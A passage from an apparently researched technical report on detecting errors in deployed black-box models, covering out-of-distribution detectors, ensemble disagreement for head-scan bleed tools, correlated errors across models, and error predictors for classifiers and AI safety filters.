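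In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested how well such training generalizes by training a classifier on CIFAR-10 with outliers from a set of small photographs. Detection improved on most collections of unfamiliar classes, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from photographs. However, the classifier's accuracy on familiar objects in altered images was more than 10% lower than after ordinary training, because it had learned to be unsure about a wide range of inputs.

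Li and colleagues also tried giving the classifier an extra "other" class. They trained it to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the examples of "other". It correctly classed bottles and cans as "other", because they resemble cups. It failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. They conclude that an extra class works only when the training outliers resemble later ones, which they consider unrealistic for self-driving cars, where each surprise may be different.

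Both methods require retraining the model, so a hospital with a sealed product can't use them. It could train a separate detector on sample outliers, but that detector would depend on the choice of samples in the same way.

### Detectors that look only at inputs

A detector doesn't need examples of failure if it measures how far an input departs from normal ones. Some of the scores in the previous section measure this using the model's activations. An input-only detector measures it from the scan, photograph or sensor reading itself, so it doesn't even need the model's answer.

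One common tool is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input into a short list of numbers and then tries to rebuild it. If φ is the compressing part and ψ the rebuilding part, the suspicion score is the reconstruction error,

s(x) = ‖x − ψ(φ(x))‖².

Training the network on normal inputs makes its reconstruction error small for them. Designers hope the error will be large for unfamiliar inputs, which the network was not trained to reconstruct. But because the score depends only on the input x, it is the same whichever model is being checked. If two products analyse the same scan and only one is right, the detector must flag both answers or neither.

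Another option is to estimate the probability density p(x) of normal inputs and flag inputs where it is low. Li and colleagues point out that a detector instead needs the probability that x is unfamiliar. By Bayes' rule, this depends on the ratio p(x | unfamiliar)/p(x), and normal data alone provide no information about the numerator.

They illustrate this with inputs that are single numbers. Familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Under a perfect model of the familiar inputs, −2 and 2 are equally suspicious, although −2 is far more likely to be familiar. Scoring inputs by their distance from 0 gives an AUROC of about 0.86. Treating larger numbers as more suspicious gives 0.92, but choosing that score requires knowing on which side the unfamiliar inputs lie. Li and colleagues saw the same conflict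 in real data. They fitted a density model to the activations of an image classifier and found that deliberately worsening the fit improved detection of unfamiliar images.

### Comparing batches with two-sample tests

Statisticians have long used two-sample tests to ask whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, applied them to machine learning. They first reduced each image to a few numbers, for instance the 32 combinations of pixels that vary most. For each number, they then compared old and new data with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions,

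Z = max over z of |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|.

Running 32 tests gives 32 chances of a false alarm. To keep the overall chance below 5%, the detector raised an alarm only if the smallest p-value was below 0.05/32, or about 0.0016.

Across the shifts they tried, tests on a trained classifier's outputs worked best. One version needs only the labels, so it is available to someone with black-box access. As an invented example, suppose a tool marks 240 of 1,000 scans in one quarter and 300 of 1,000 in the next. If the underlying rate had not changed, the best estimate would be 270 marked and 730 unmarked in each quarter. The chi-squared statistic, which adds up (observed − expected)²/expected over the four counts, is

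2 × 30²/270 + 2 × 30²/730 ≈ 9.1.

This is well above 3.84, the cut-off for a 5% chance of a false alarm. The hospital would know that something had changed, but the reason might be that more of its patients had bleeds.

Rabanser and colleagues also suggest a way to assess whether a shift is harmful. They train a second classifier to tell new data from old, have a person label the cases it most confidently classifies as new, and measure the monitored model's accuracy on those cases. The other tests can't pick out individual cases because they compare only whole batches.

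### An input-only detector on a runway

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) compares different kinds of detector on a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The model made an error on 20.2% of 2,212 simulated test images, by a strict standard that requires a close match to the runway's true outline.

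One detector used hand-written rules to check that the aircraft's position and angle were within the limits of a normal approach. A second, input-only detector measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and quantity of edges, and flagged the image if any was extreme compared with the training set. A third used the model's logits and flagged values outside the ranges typical of correct answers. Dario and colleagues report flags as shares of all images. These shares convert into the measures used here as follows.

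| Detector | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on position and angle | 23% | 20% | 22% |
| Input-only | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| Logits | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| All three together | 48% | 39% | 24% |

The input-only detector did little better than flagging images at random, which would give a precision of about 20%. The detectors caught partly different errors, so combining them more than doubled the sensitivity. However, the combination also flagged 39% of the correct answers, and Dario and colleagues consider this false-alarm rate too high for a safety-critical system.

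The results were different on damaged images. Under heavy random noise, the runway model was wrong on 81.6% of images. The input-only detector flagged all of these errors, while the logit detector caught only about 6%. But under light noise, the input-only detector flagged practically every image, although the model still got 68% of them right. It could also miss errors when its four measurements did not pick up the damage. Under a medium level of frosted blur, which imitates looking through frosted glass, it caught only about 16% of the errors.

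### Unfamiliar and wrong are different properties

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues, as Jaeger and colleagues do, that researchers should test detectors on errors rather than on unfamiliar inputs. It defines a model's scope as the set of inputs the model answers correctly, so a perfect detector would flag exactly the inputs outside that scope. Every model has a different scope, even when the training data is the same. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) also judges a detector by whether it rejects wrong answers and accepts right ones, however familiar the input.

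Suppose a model receives 1,000 inputs, of which 100 are unfamiliar, and a detector identifies those 100 and no others.

| | Wrong answers | Right answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar, so flagged | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Familiar, so not flagged | 60 | 840 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The detector distinguishes unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. But it catches only 40 of the 100 errors (a sensitivity of 40%) and raises 60 false alarms, with a precision of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 6.7%. Better recognition of unfamiliar inputs can't improve any of these error-detection figures.

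Guérin and colleagues ran this thought experiment on real classifiers. They combined 27 sets of unfamiliar images with two network designs and used the known labels to simulate a perfect detector of unfamiliar images. When the unfamiliar images belonged to new classes, the detector still missed more than 7% of the errors in most cases. It did worse when the images showed known classes but had been blurred, brightened or altered to fool the model.

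The 7% miss rate depends on how many unfamiliar images the test contains, so it may be less tolerable than it sounds. One of the classifiers tested was wrong on 6.3% of ordinary images. If half of all inputs belonged to new classes, which the classifier must get wrong, a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would catch 94% of the classifier's errors. If only 1% of inputs belonged to new classes, the same detector would catch about 14%. A benchmark with many unfamiliar images can therefore make such a detector look much more useful than it would be in a hospital where nearly every scan is ordinary.

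The point at which inputs become unfamiliar is also hard to define. When Guérin and colleagues brightened the test images, accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then to 55.2% and 37.9% as the images became brighter. People could disagree about whether the first increase made the images unfamiliar, but they would usually agree on which answers were wrong. Networks can also be wrong about familiar images. One of theirs misclassified 127 of the 50,000 images it had been trained on.

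Some safety engineers define "out-of-distribution" more broadly. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) describe three signs that a traffic-sign reader in a European car might encounter, and count all three as out-of-distribution in some sense. The first is a Chinese sign, which is outside the conditions the system was designed for. The second is a rare European sign, which is within those conditions but hardly appears in the training data. The third is well represented in the data, but the model has failed to learn it. The broader definition covers more errors, but it doesn't help an input-only detector with the third sign, because that sign looks normal.

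### Do the detectors even recognise what is unfamiliar?

Guérin and colleagues say that unfamiliarity is the wrong target, while Li and colleagues argue that the usual detectors don't even measure it. A classifier learns only what it needs to separate its own classes. Li and colleagues trained one on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Because it had never needed to tell dogs from cats, its activations for the two overlapped almost completely, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537.

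Scores based on the model's uncertainty have a different weakness, because a model can be unsure about a familiar input. Many ImageNet photographs, for example, show several objects, so more than one label may be right. Li and colleagues found that uncertainty scores barely separated such photographs from images of unknown classes (AUROC around 0.6). They count this as a failure, though it matters less to someone who wants to catch wrong answers.

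They also argue that better uncertainty estimates will not solve the problem. As training data grows, the models in an ensemble tend to agree more, even on inputs unlike any in the data. In an experiment with a classifier for aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, a related method became worse at detecting unfamiliar images as its training set grew. Detection improved only slowly with model size. Even with the largest model they tried, a classifier trained on both familiar and unfamiliar images could not fully separate the two.

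Balachandran replies that some apparent failures come from the test rather than the method, as with the memos. This explains only a little, because in a check of 24 standard pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets, the warning sign of such a leak appeared in just one, and Balachandran attributes that one to the difficulty of the pair. Balachandran presents the two papers as complementary. The gap between detectors with and without labelled examples supports Li and colleagues' main argument.

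### When a detector of unfamiliar inputs is still useful

In the invented example, the model is wrong on 40% of unfamiliar inputs and 6.7% of familiar ones. Sending the 100 unfamiliar inputs to a reviewer who corrects every error would fix 40 errors and reduce the error rate among the remaining answers from 10% to 6.7%. Sending 100 random inputs would fix only about 10. Reviewing the unfamiliar inputs is therefore worthwhile if a missed error costs more than 2.5 times as much as a review. That is easily true of a missed brain bleed, but may not be true of a mislabelled holiday photograph.

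The case for flagging unfamiliar inputs is stronger when the right answer, such as a new sign or disease, is not among the model's possible answers. The model is then always wrong, so correctly flagging an unfamiliar input always catches an error. The model also has almost no chance of being right when the camera is broken or the image is badly corrupted, and the runway test suggests that a simple input check can catch these problems when a detector inside the model does not.

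The case is weaker for mild changes that a good model should handle, such as scans from a new hospital. Li and colleagues recommend making the model robust to these changes instead of flagging them. If a hospital's detector flagged every scan from a new machine, doctors would have to review all of them, even if the model was as accurate on them as before.

A detector of unfamiliar inputs can also be combined with a detector of ordinary mistakes. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* gives each input two scores, one for familiarity and one for confidence in the answer, and accepts the answer only if each score passes its threshold. Using two scores was clearly better than using one when the unfamiliar images were very different from the training data, but added little when they were similar. In the invented example, the confidence score would be needed to find the 60 errors among the 900 familiar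 inputs. A user who sees only the final label would need other evidence to find them.

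## Does disagreement with other models reveal an error?

Someone who sees only the monitored model's final label can run other models on the same input and compare the answers. The label is more likely to be right if independently built models agree with it, and a person can review the cases where they disagree. The other models can have any design, unlike the members of a deep ensemble, which are retrained copies of the monitored model. This method also differs from asking one model the same question repeatedly and from training a model to predict the monitored model's errors.

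### Five second opinions on a head scan

Fang and colleagues (*npj Digital Medicine*, October 2025) built a detector of this kind for tools that detect bleeding in head scans. Their Ensembled Monitoring Model (EMM) consists of five neural networks with different architectures, each trained separately to classify a scan as "bleed" or "no bleed". The training set contained up to 18,370 labelled scans from a public 2019 competition, and 41% of them showed a bleed. The level of agreement is the share of the five networks whose output matches the monitored model's, so it can only be 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%.

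The test set was 2,919 scans from Stanford, the researchers' own institution, and 1,315 of them showed a bleed. Fang and colleagues monitored two models: the sealed FDA-cleared product described earlier and an open-source model that had come second in the competition. They retrained the open-source model on half of the competition scans and the EMM on the other half, so the two had no training scans in common. They could not ensure this for the commercial product, which may have been trained on the same scans as the EMM.

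These are the counts for the commercial product. The paper sorts them into "positive" and "negative" cases. These labels must refer to the product's answers, because otherwise the rows would not add up to 1,315 scans with a bleed.

| Product's answer | All five networks agreed | At least one disagreed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bleed", correct | 632 | 151 | 783 |
| "No bleed", correct | 847 | 697 | 1,544 |
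| "Bleed", wrong | 21 | 39 | 60 |
| "No bleed", wrong | 117 | 415 | 532 |
| Total | 1,617 | 1,302 | 2,919 |

The following percentages are calculated from the paper's counts. The product made 592 errors, and at least one network disagreed with it on 454 of them. A hospital that flagged every disagreement would therefore catch 77% of the errors (the detector's sensitivity) and miss the other 138. But it would flag 1,302 scans, of which the product had read 848 (65%) correctly. Those 848 are 36% of all the scans the product read correctly, which is the false-alarm rate. Disagreement is still informative, since the product was wrong on 35% of the scans with some disagreement and on 8.5% of those with none.

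Flagging 45% of all scans would save little work, so Fang and colleagues set stricter thresholds after consulting radiologists and checking how accurate the product was at each level of agreement. When the product answers "bleed", the EMM reports decreased confidence if at most two of the five networks agree. When the product answers "no bleed", it reports decreased confidence only if none agree. For either answer, it reports increased confidence if all five agree and leaves confidence unchanged at the levels in between.

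The researchers then resampled the test scans to imitate places where 30%, 15% or 5% of scans show a bleed. They assumed that a radiologist who reviewed a flagged scan would always read it correctly. The gains below are relative increases in the accuracy of each type of answer.

| Scans with a bleed | "Bleed" answers: gain | "Bleed" answers: false alarms | "No bleed" answers: gain | "No bleed" answers: false alarms |
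|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| 15% | 11% | 0.45% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 38% | 0.14% | 0.41% | 1.4% |

For "bleed" answers, the gain was larger than the false-alarm figure at every prevalence. For "no bleed" answers, the gain was clearly larger at 30% prevalence, about equal at 15%, and smaller at 5%, because at 5% the product's "no bleed" answers were already right 98% of the time. The results for the open-source model were similar.

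The gains and the false alarms seem to be percentages of different totals, so they are easier to compare as numbers of scans. Out of 1,000 scans with a prevalence of 5%, the product would miss about 20 bleeds. The EMM would flag about 4 of them, along with 13 or 14 correct "no bleed" answers. At a prevalence of 30%, the product would miss about 121 bleeds, and the EMM would flag about 23 of them, with around 10 false alarms. The strict threshold finds only about 19% of missed bleeds, although at least one network disagreed with the product on 78% of them.

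The detector may be worth using at 5%. Comparing the percentages directly gives a missed bleed about the same weight as an unnecessary second look, but many hospitals would accept three or four second looks to find one missed bleed. This matters in practice because only 6.5% of the scans from Stanford's emergency units showed a bleed.

### Labelled scans instead of model access

The EMM needs access only to the product's answers, but it also needs labelled scans. Its performance levelled off at around 10,000 training scans and with four or five networks. A hospital that also wanted to monitor a tool for broken ribs would have to start again with labelled images of ribs, and would need further labelled cases to choose the thresholds. Even the competition scans are free only for academic and other non-commercial use.

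Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) add in a later policy brief, *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, that the EMM's performance varied by gender, age and racial group. They suspect that some groups were too rare in the training data, or that the training and test patients differed too much.

In other work, the same Stanford laboratory tried to reduce the labelling. Carey reports in *Model monitors radiology AI tools for potential failures* that Camila Gonzalez and colleagues trained a model on the hospital's own scans and on findings that a language model extracted from the radiologists' reports. Their model turns each scan into a list of numbers, which the detector uses to measure how far a new scan lies from past scans in which the commercial product correctly found no bleed. If the product finds no bleed in the new scan but the distance is large, the answer is suspicious.

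The commercial product missed 206 of 567 bleeds, for a sensitivity of 64%. Adding the detector raised sensitivity to 75% at one threshold and 81% at another, with moderate increases in false positives. The detector therefore recovered roughly a third of the missed bleeds at the first threshold and nearly half at the second.

### When the other models make the same mistake

The 138 errors on which the models agreed mostly involved extremely subtle bleeds or features that looked very much like blood. These errors are worse for a doctor than ordinary ones because the detector reports increased confidence in a wrong answer.

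If the five networks failed independently of the product and of one another, they would rarely all miss a bleed that the product missed. The product missed 532 of 1,315 bleeds, or 40%. Five independent networks that each missed 40% would all miss a given bleed with probability 0.4⁵, or about 1%, so only about 5 of the 532 missed bleeds would have drawn no disagreement. The actual number was 117. To reach that number, independent networks would each have to miss 74% of the bleeds that the product missed.

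Some bleeds are hard for every model. Fang and colleagues examined 281 scans in detail and found that, among those with a bleed, the volume of blood influenced agreement most. The meta-analysis *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* found a similar pattern across products. Sensitivity fell between validation studies and clinical use, by 0.066 for research algorithms and 0.077 for commercial systems. In both groups, the fall was steepest for bleeds between the brain and the skull. A research model may therefore be least useful for checking a commercial one on these bleeds.

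Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models that answer yes or no will be wrong together. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the overlap expected from independent errors, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. The overlap cannot exceed the smaller of the two error rates. For example, if the monitored model is wrong on 10% of inputs and a second model on 5%, the formula gives these results for 1,000 inputs.

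| Correlation between errors | Both wrong | Errors revealed by disagreement | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 5 | 95 | 45 |
| 0.3 | 25 | 75 | 25 |
| 0.69 (the maximum here) | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Both models have the same accuracy in every row, but the detector's sensitivity ranges from 95% to 50%. Correlation also reduces false alarms, so a detector that rarely disagrees with a correct answer may seem reliable only because it resembles the monitored model.

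### An old assumption about independent programs

Software engineers faced this problem in the 1980s. In N-version programming, separate teams write several programs from one specification, and a voting system compares the outputs. Two such programs controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much. Railway signals around Gothenburg turned red when two programs disagreed. Some engineers also proposed testing programs by running two versions side by side and treating any output they agreed on as correct. All of this relied on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently.

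*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

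Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the tests. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates imply that two or more would have failed together on about 127 tests. They did so on 1,255, about ten times as many. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the faults were shared because programmers had misunderstood the same thing. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Students at both universities contributed to the shared faults, so the faults did not all come from one course or one group of friends.

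Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one small application. They concluded that calculations that assume programs fail independently could overstate the reliability of comparing them, but not that comparing them was useless. Their proposed explanation, that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, also fits the subtle bleeds.

### Are models from different companies independent?

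The best recent measurements come from language models, because researchers can give hundreds of them the same questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On one leaderboard of 71 models, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

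Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors with each other, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. One pair of models, from Google and the AI company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. A hospital or company that buys a black-box model could easily check it against a closely related model without knowing they are related.

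Adding more models helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine language models from seven developers 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The study summarised their independence with a formula from survey statistics. For k models whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the effective number of independent votes is

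k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, this comes to 2.18. Adding more models at that correlation would never raise the number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. This may partly explain why the EMM gained little from a fifth network.

All nine models were wrong on 51 questions. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The models all gave the same answer on 319 questions, and 29 of those answers (9.1%) were wrong. Each question had three possible answers, so the models could all be wrong and still disagree, as they did on the other 22 of the 51. A detector based on disagreement could still have flagged those 22. A bleed detector has only two possible answers, so models that are all wrong always agree. Some of the errors Kohli counted are debatable, because the "right" answer was whichever one most of 100 people had chosen.

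Correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often the whole group fails together. In this invented example, models A, B and C answer four questions.

| Question | Wrong in the first case | Wrong in the second case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | C |

In both cases, every model is wrong twice and every pair shares exactly one error, so the pairwise correlations are identical. But all three models fail together only in the second case, on question 1. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that pairwise correlations don't determine how often all the models in a group fail together, and measures the discrepancy in real models. Among 67 models from 21 providers, all were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while a statistical model fitted to all the pairwise correlations predicted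 2.3%. The 17 problems are a small sample, and newer models may well solve some of them, but anyone who wants to know how often a panel fails together has to measure it directly on labelled cases.

Choosing a second model from a different developer, as is often advised, seems to help only a little. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight language models from five families on whether claims were true, reading the models' judgments from their activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the activations, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The formula shows that a lower correlation may not help much, because a second model that is more independent but less accurate can share just as many errors with the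 first. When choosing a second model, its accuracy on the task matters at least as much as who developed it.

Correlated errors do more damage to voting than to error detection. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions and found that when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so at least 83% of the best model's errors drew disagreement from some other model. Flagging every disagreement among 15 models would also flag many correct answers, which is the problem the EMM had with only five networks.

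Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to prove that two models share some errors, even when the tester doesn't know the right answers. They give both models a pair of claims of which exactly one must be true, such as that 61 is below 72 and that 61 is above 72. If both models accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is false. On three of the datasets, after correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, such contradictions accounted for 30% to 78% of the false claims that both models accepted in their text output. But if both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, this method can't distinguish their shared error from agreement on the truth. It also can't be used on a bleed detector that answers a single fixed question, because the detector can't be given such a pair of claims.

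### The radiologist's report as a second opinion

A hospital can also compare a model's output with the radiologist's report, and language models have made this practical on a large scale. *Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT* (Rohren, Ahmadzade and colleagues, 2025) studied 332,809 head scans from 37 American radiology practices that used Aidoc's commercial bleed detector. ChatGPT extracted the findings from the radiologists' reports. In a check of 200 random cases, it was right about every report it classed as describing a bleed and 98.8% of those it classed as describing none.

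The comparison showed that the odds of a false positive from the product were about seven times as high on Philips scanners, and nearly four times as high when the image contained artefacts. A hospital that knows this can treat a positive result from such a scan with more caution.

Reports arrive only after the radiologist has read the scan, so this kind of monitoring can't warn that radiologist. The labels can also be wrong. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a similar system by Coombs and colleagues, in which people inspect the cases where the report and the model disagree. The review notes that the tool that extracts the labels also needs checking.

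The report is also not independent if the radiologist saw the model's answer first. In the study by Rohren and colleagues, radiologists using the product had a sensitivity of 93.6%, so they missed some bleeds. If the product missed the same bleeds, comparing its answers with the reports would show agreement.

The dependence may grow with time. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) simulated the monitoring of two commercial chest X-ray tools at two British hospital trusts. Four readers at each trust accepted or rejected the tools' findings in ten sessions over three months. Agreement showed no trend at one trust, but at the other the fitted chance that a reader accepted the output rose from about 70% at the start to about 83% by the tenth session.

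Luis and colleagues had four readers and no true answers to compare against, so they could not tell whether the readers had learned when to trust the tools or had begun to rely on them too much. Over-reliance would lead the readers to repeat more of the tools' errors in their reports, and a detector based on those reports would find fewer of those errors.

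## Can a second model learn when the first one is wrong?

A detector can also learn from the monitored model's past mistakes. Someone runs the monitored model on examples with known answers and records whether each output was right or wrong. A second model, the error predictor, trains on this record. Given a new input x and the monitored model's output ŷ, it estimates

c(x, ŷ) = P(y = ŷ | x, ŷ),

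the probability that ŷ matches the unknown true answer y. The suspicion score is 1 − c.

The Danish hospital could have built such a record from the 844 head scans that the neuroradiologists read. Each entry would contain a scan, RAPID ICH's answer and whether that answer was right, giving 633 correct answers and 211 errors. Building it would require no access to the tool's internals. But only 8 of the errors were missed bleeds, so an error predictor could learn a fair amount about false positives and very little about missed bleeds, which are usually more dangerous.

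An error predictor is trained on the monitored model's mistakes, unlike the comparison models in the previous section, which learned only the task. It could therefore in principle find weaknesses peculiar to one product.

### Noise or lack of knowledge

*Detecting and Mitigating Test-time Failure Risks via Model-agnostic Uncertainty Learning* (Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum, 2021) introduced Risk Advisor, an early error predictor that works with any kind of classifier. It also tries to identify why an output is risky. The cause may be noise in the data (aleatoric uncertainty), where very similar inputs can have different right answers, or a lack of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty), where the training data contained too few examples like the new input.

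Risk Advisor consists of ten error predictors. Each uses gradient boosting, which builds a series of small decision trees, with each new tree correcting the errors of the earlier ones. All ten learn from the classifier's training data and from whether it classified each example correctly, but they use different random seeds and subsamples. For a new input, each predictor gives a probability of error, and Risk Advisor averages these to get P̄. It then splits the entropy of this average, H(P̄), into two parts, using the same subtraction as Monte Carlo dropout. The average of the predictors' individual entropies measures noise, and the remainder, which reflects their disagreement, measures lack of knowledge.

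Noise is high where the predictors' training data mixes the first model's right and wrong answers, so each predictor puts the chance of error near 0.5. Lack of knowledge is high where the predictors had little training data, so their estimates tend to differ. More training examples might fix the lack of knowledge but not the noise, so a noisy case is better passed to a person.

The overall risk score is P̄ + H(P̄), with the entropy calculated in base-2 logarithms. The score peaks at P̄ = 2/3 and then falls, so an input with an estimated 100% chance of error scores 1.0, about the same as one with a 23% chance. This flaw matters little if the estimated chance of error rarely exceeds two-thirds.

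Lahoti and colleagues tested Risk Advisor on 27 combinations of dataset and classifier. Its AUROC for detecting errors was higher than that of the classifier's own confidence in 23 combinations, equal in three and lower in one, a random forest that predicted heart disease. The table shows averages of the published figures. The first four rows each cover six datasets about people, patients or wines, and the last row covers three image collections.

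| Classifier | Own confidence | Risk Advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Small neural network | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Random forest | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Support vector machine | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Image networks | 0.89 | 0.90 |

The lack-of-knowledge score was less consistent. With classifiers trained only on white wines, it separated red wines from white ones with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.91, but with classifiers trained only on men's census records, it hardly separated women's records from men's (0.48 to 0.57). The score was still useful for choosing new training data. In the heart-disease test, the researchers retrained a logistic regression after adding the patients with the highest scores. Its accuracy on patients from new places rose from about 60% to 90% once they had added 20% of the available patients. When they chose patients in other ways, accuracy stayed around 70%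 even after they had added 40%.

Risk Advisor needs the classifier's training data, which a hospital with a sealed product doesn't have. Training data also provides few errors to learn from. The network mentioned earlier misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training images. Labelled cases that weren't used in training would avoid both problems.

### Testing on data unlike the record

An error predictor helps little with unexpected errors unless it works on data unlike the data it learned from. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) tested this in *CorrectGuard* on safety filters, which decide whether a text sent to an AI system is harmful or malicious. Some AI services promise that no employee will read their customers' messages, so nobody can check the filter's decisions on them. An error predictor for such a service has to learn from public data and then judge decisions on private data.

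The researchers used about 46,500 texts from 13 public datasets, including harmful requests, several kinds of malicious instruction and harmless requests. They left out one dataset at a time, trained the error predictors on the other twelve and tested them on the one left out. The averages below give each dataset equal weight.

The study tested three filters with public weights but treated them as black boxes, using only their yes-or-no decisions. The filters were right 58%, 68% and 69% of the time. Their errors came mainly from missing between 46% and 59% of the texts they should have flagged.

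The most expensive error predictor was GPT-5.4, a large language model. It received instructions, ten examples of right and wrong decisions, the new text and the filter's decision, and output "correct" or "incorrect". The researchers tried three versions, two of which used software to choose better examples or instructions. They also fine-tuned three smaller language models on the filter's right and wrong decisions, and Phi-4 did best of the three. A much cheaper predictor was a small neural network that received the filter's decision and an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that represents the text's meaning. For services where even a machine may not read the messages, the researchers replaced each number with a single bit and added random noise to make a "fingerprint".

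The table shows how often each predictor judged the filter's decisions correctly. The GPT-5.4 column gives the best of the three versions for each filter.

| Filter | Assuming every decision is correct | GPT-5.4 | Phi-4 | Embedding | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 84% | 73% | 73% | 59% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 79% | 76% | 71% | 67% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 69% | 83% | 76% | 70% | 72% |

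The largest gain over assuming that every decision is correct was about 25 percentage points, for the weakest filter. GPT-5.4 caught 72% of that filter's errors with 75% precision. For Qwen3Guard, the best version caught 61% with 57% precision.

Flagging a real error adds one correct judgement compared with this baseline, and flagging a correct decision loses one. The gain is therefore

(errors flagged − correct decisions flagged) / all decisions,

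which is positive only when precision is above 50%. That is a modest requirement when a filter is wrong 42% of the time but, as the earlier worked example on precision showed, a demanding one when a model is wrong 1% of the time. These results therefore reveal little about how well an error predictor would work on an accurate product.

With Granite Guardian, two of the three GPT-5.4 versions improved on the baseline for 11 of the 13 datasets. They gained nothing on openorca, which contains harmless requests, or llmail, which contains attempts to extract information. With Qwen3Guard, the same two versions improved on only six datasets. They may have failed on openorca with Granite Guardian because it wrongly flags only about 10% of harmless texts, which leaves few errors to find. But openorca and llmail were also two of only three datasets with no other dataset of the same category in the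 collection, so the predictor had fewer similar examples to learn from when the researchers left either out. The predictor did improve on the third, so this only hints that the gains depend on having seen similar errors.

### Rankings survive better than probabilities

GPT-5.4 returned only a verdict, but the fine-tuned models and the small networks also gave probabilities. Faulkner and colleagues used these probabilities to rank the filters' decisions. Without ranking, AURC equals the filter's error rate, which was 0.33 to 0.44 on the pooled texts. The best ranking for each filter reduced AURC to between 0.17 and 0.22.

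An operator who wanted at most 15% of accepted decisions to be wrong could have accepted 37.5% to 52% of a filter's decisions, depending on the filter. At a limit of 10%, the range was 23.8% to 36.1%, so about 64% to 76% of decisions would still have needed another check. The fingerprint predictor did much worse, accepting 14.4% of GPT-OSS-Safeguard's decisions at the 10% limit and less than 2% of those from each of the other filters.

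The researchers needed true labels to find these thresholds. Without labels, an operator would have to rely on the predicted probabilities, and even the best predictor's probabilities differed from the actual share of correct decisions by about 21 percentage points on average.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, found a similar difference between ranking and probability. They trained an error predictor on language models' answers to MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects, and tested it on answers to trivia questions. Its AUROC was 0.896, almost the same as the 0.895 for a predictor trained on trivia. But its probabilities were off by 10.5 percentage points on average, compared with 2.3 for the trivia-trained predictor. Adjusting them with 5% of the labelled trivia data reduced the average error to 3.1 points. A small labelled sample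 from the new setting may therefore be enough to make the probabilities usable, but a service can't collect one if nobody is allowed to read its messages.

### Learning from other models' mistakes

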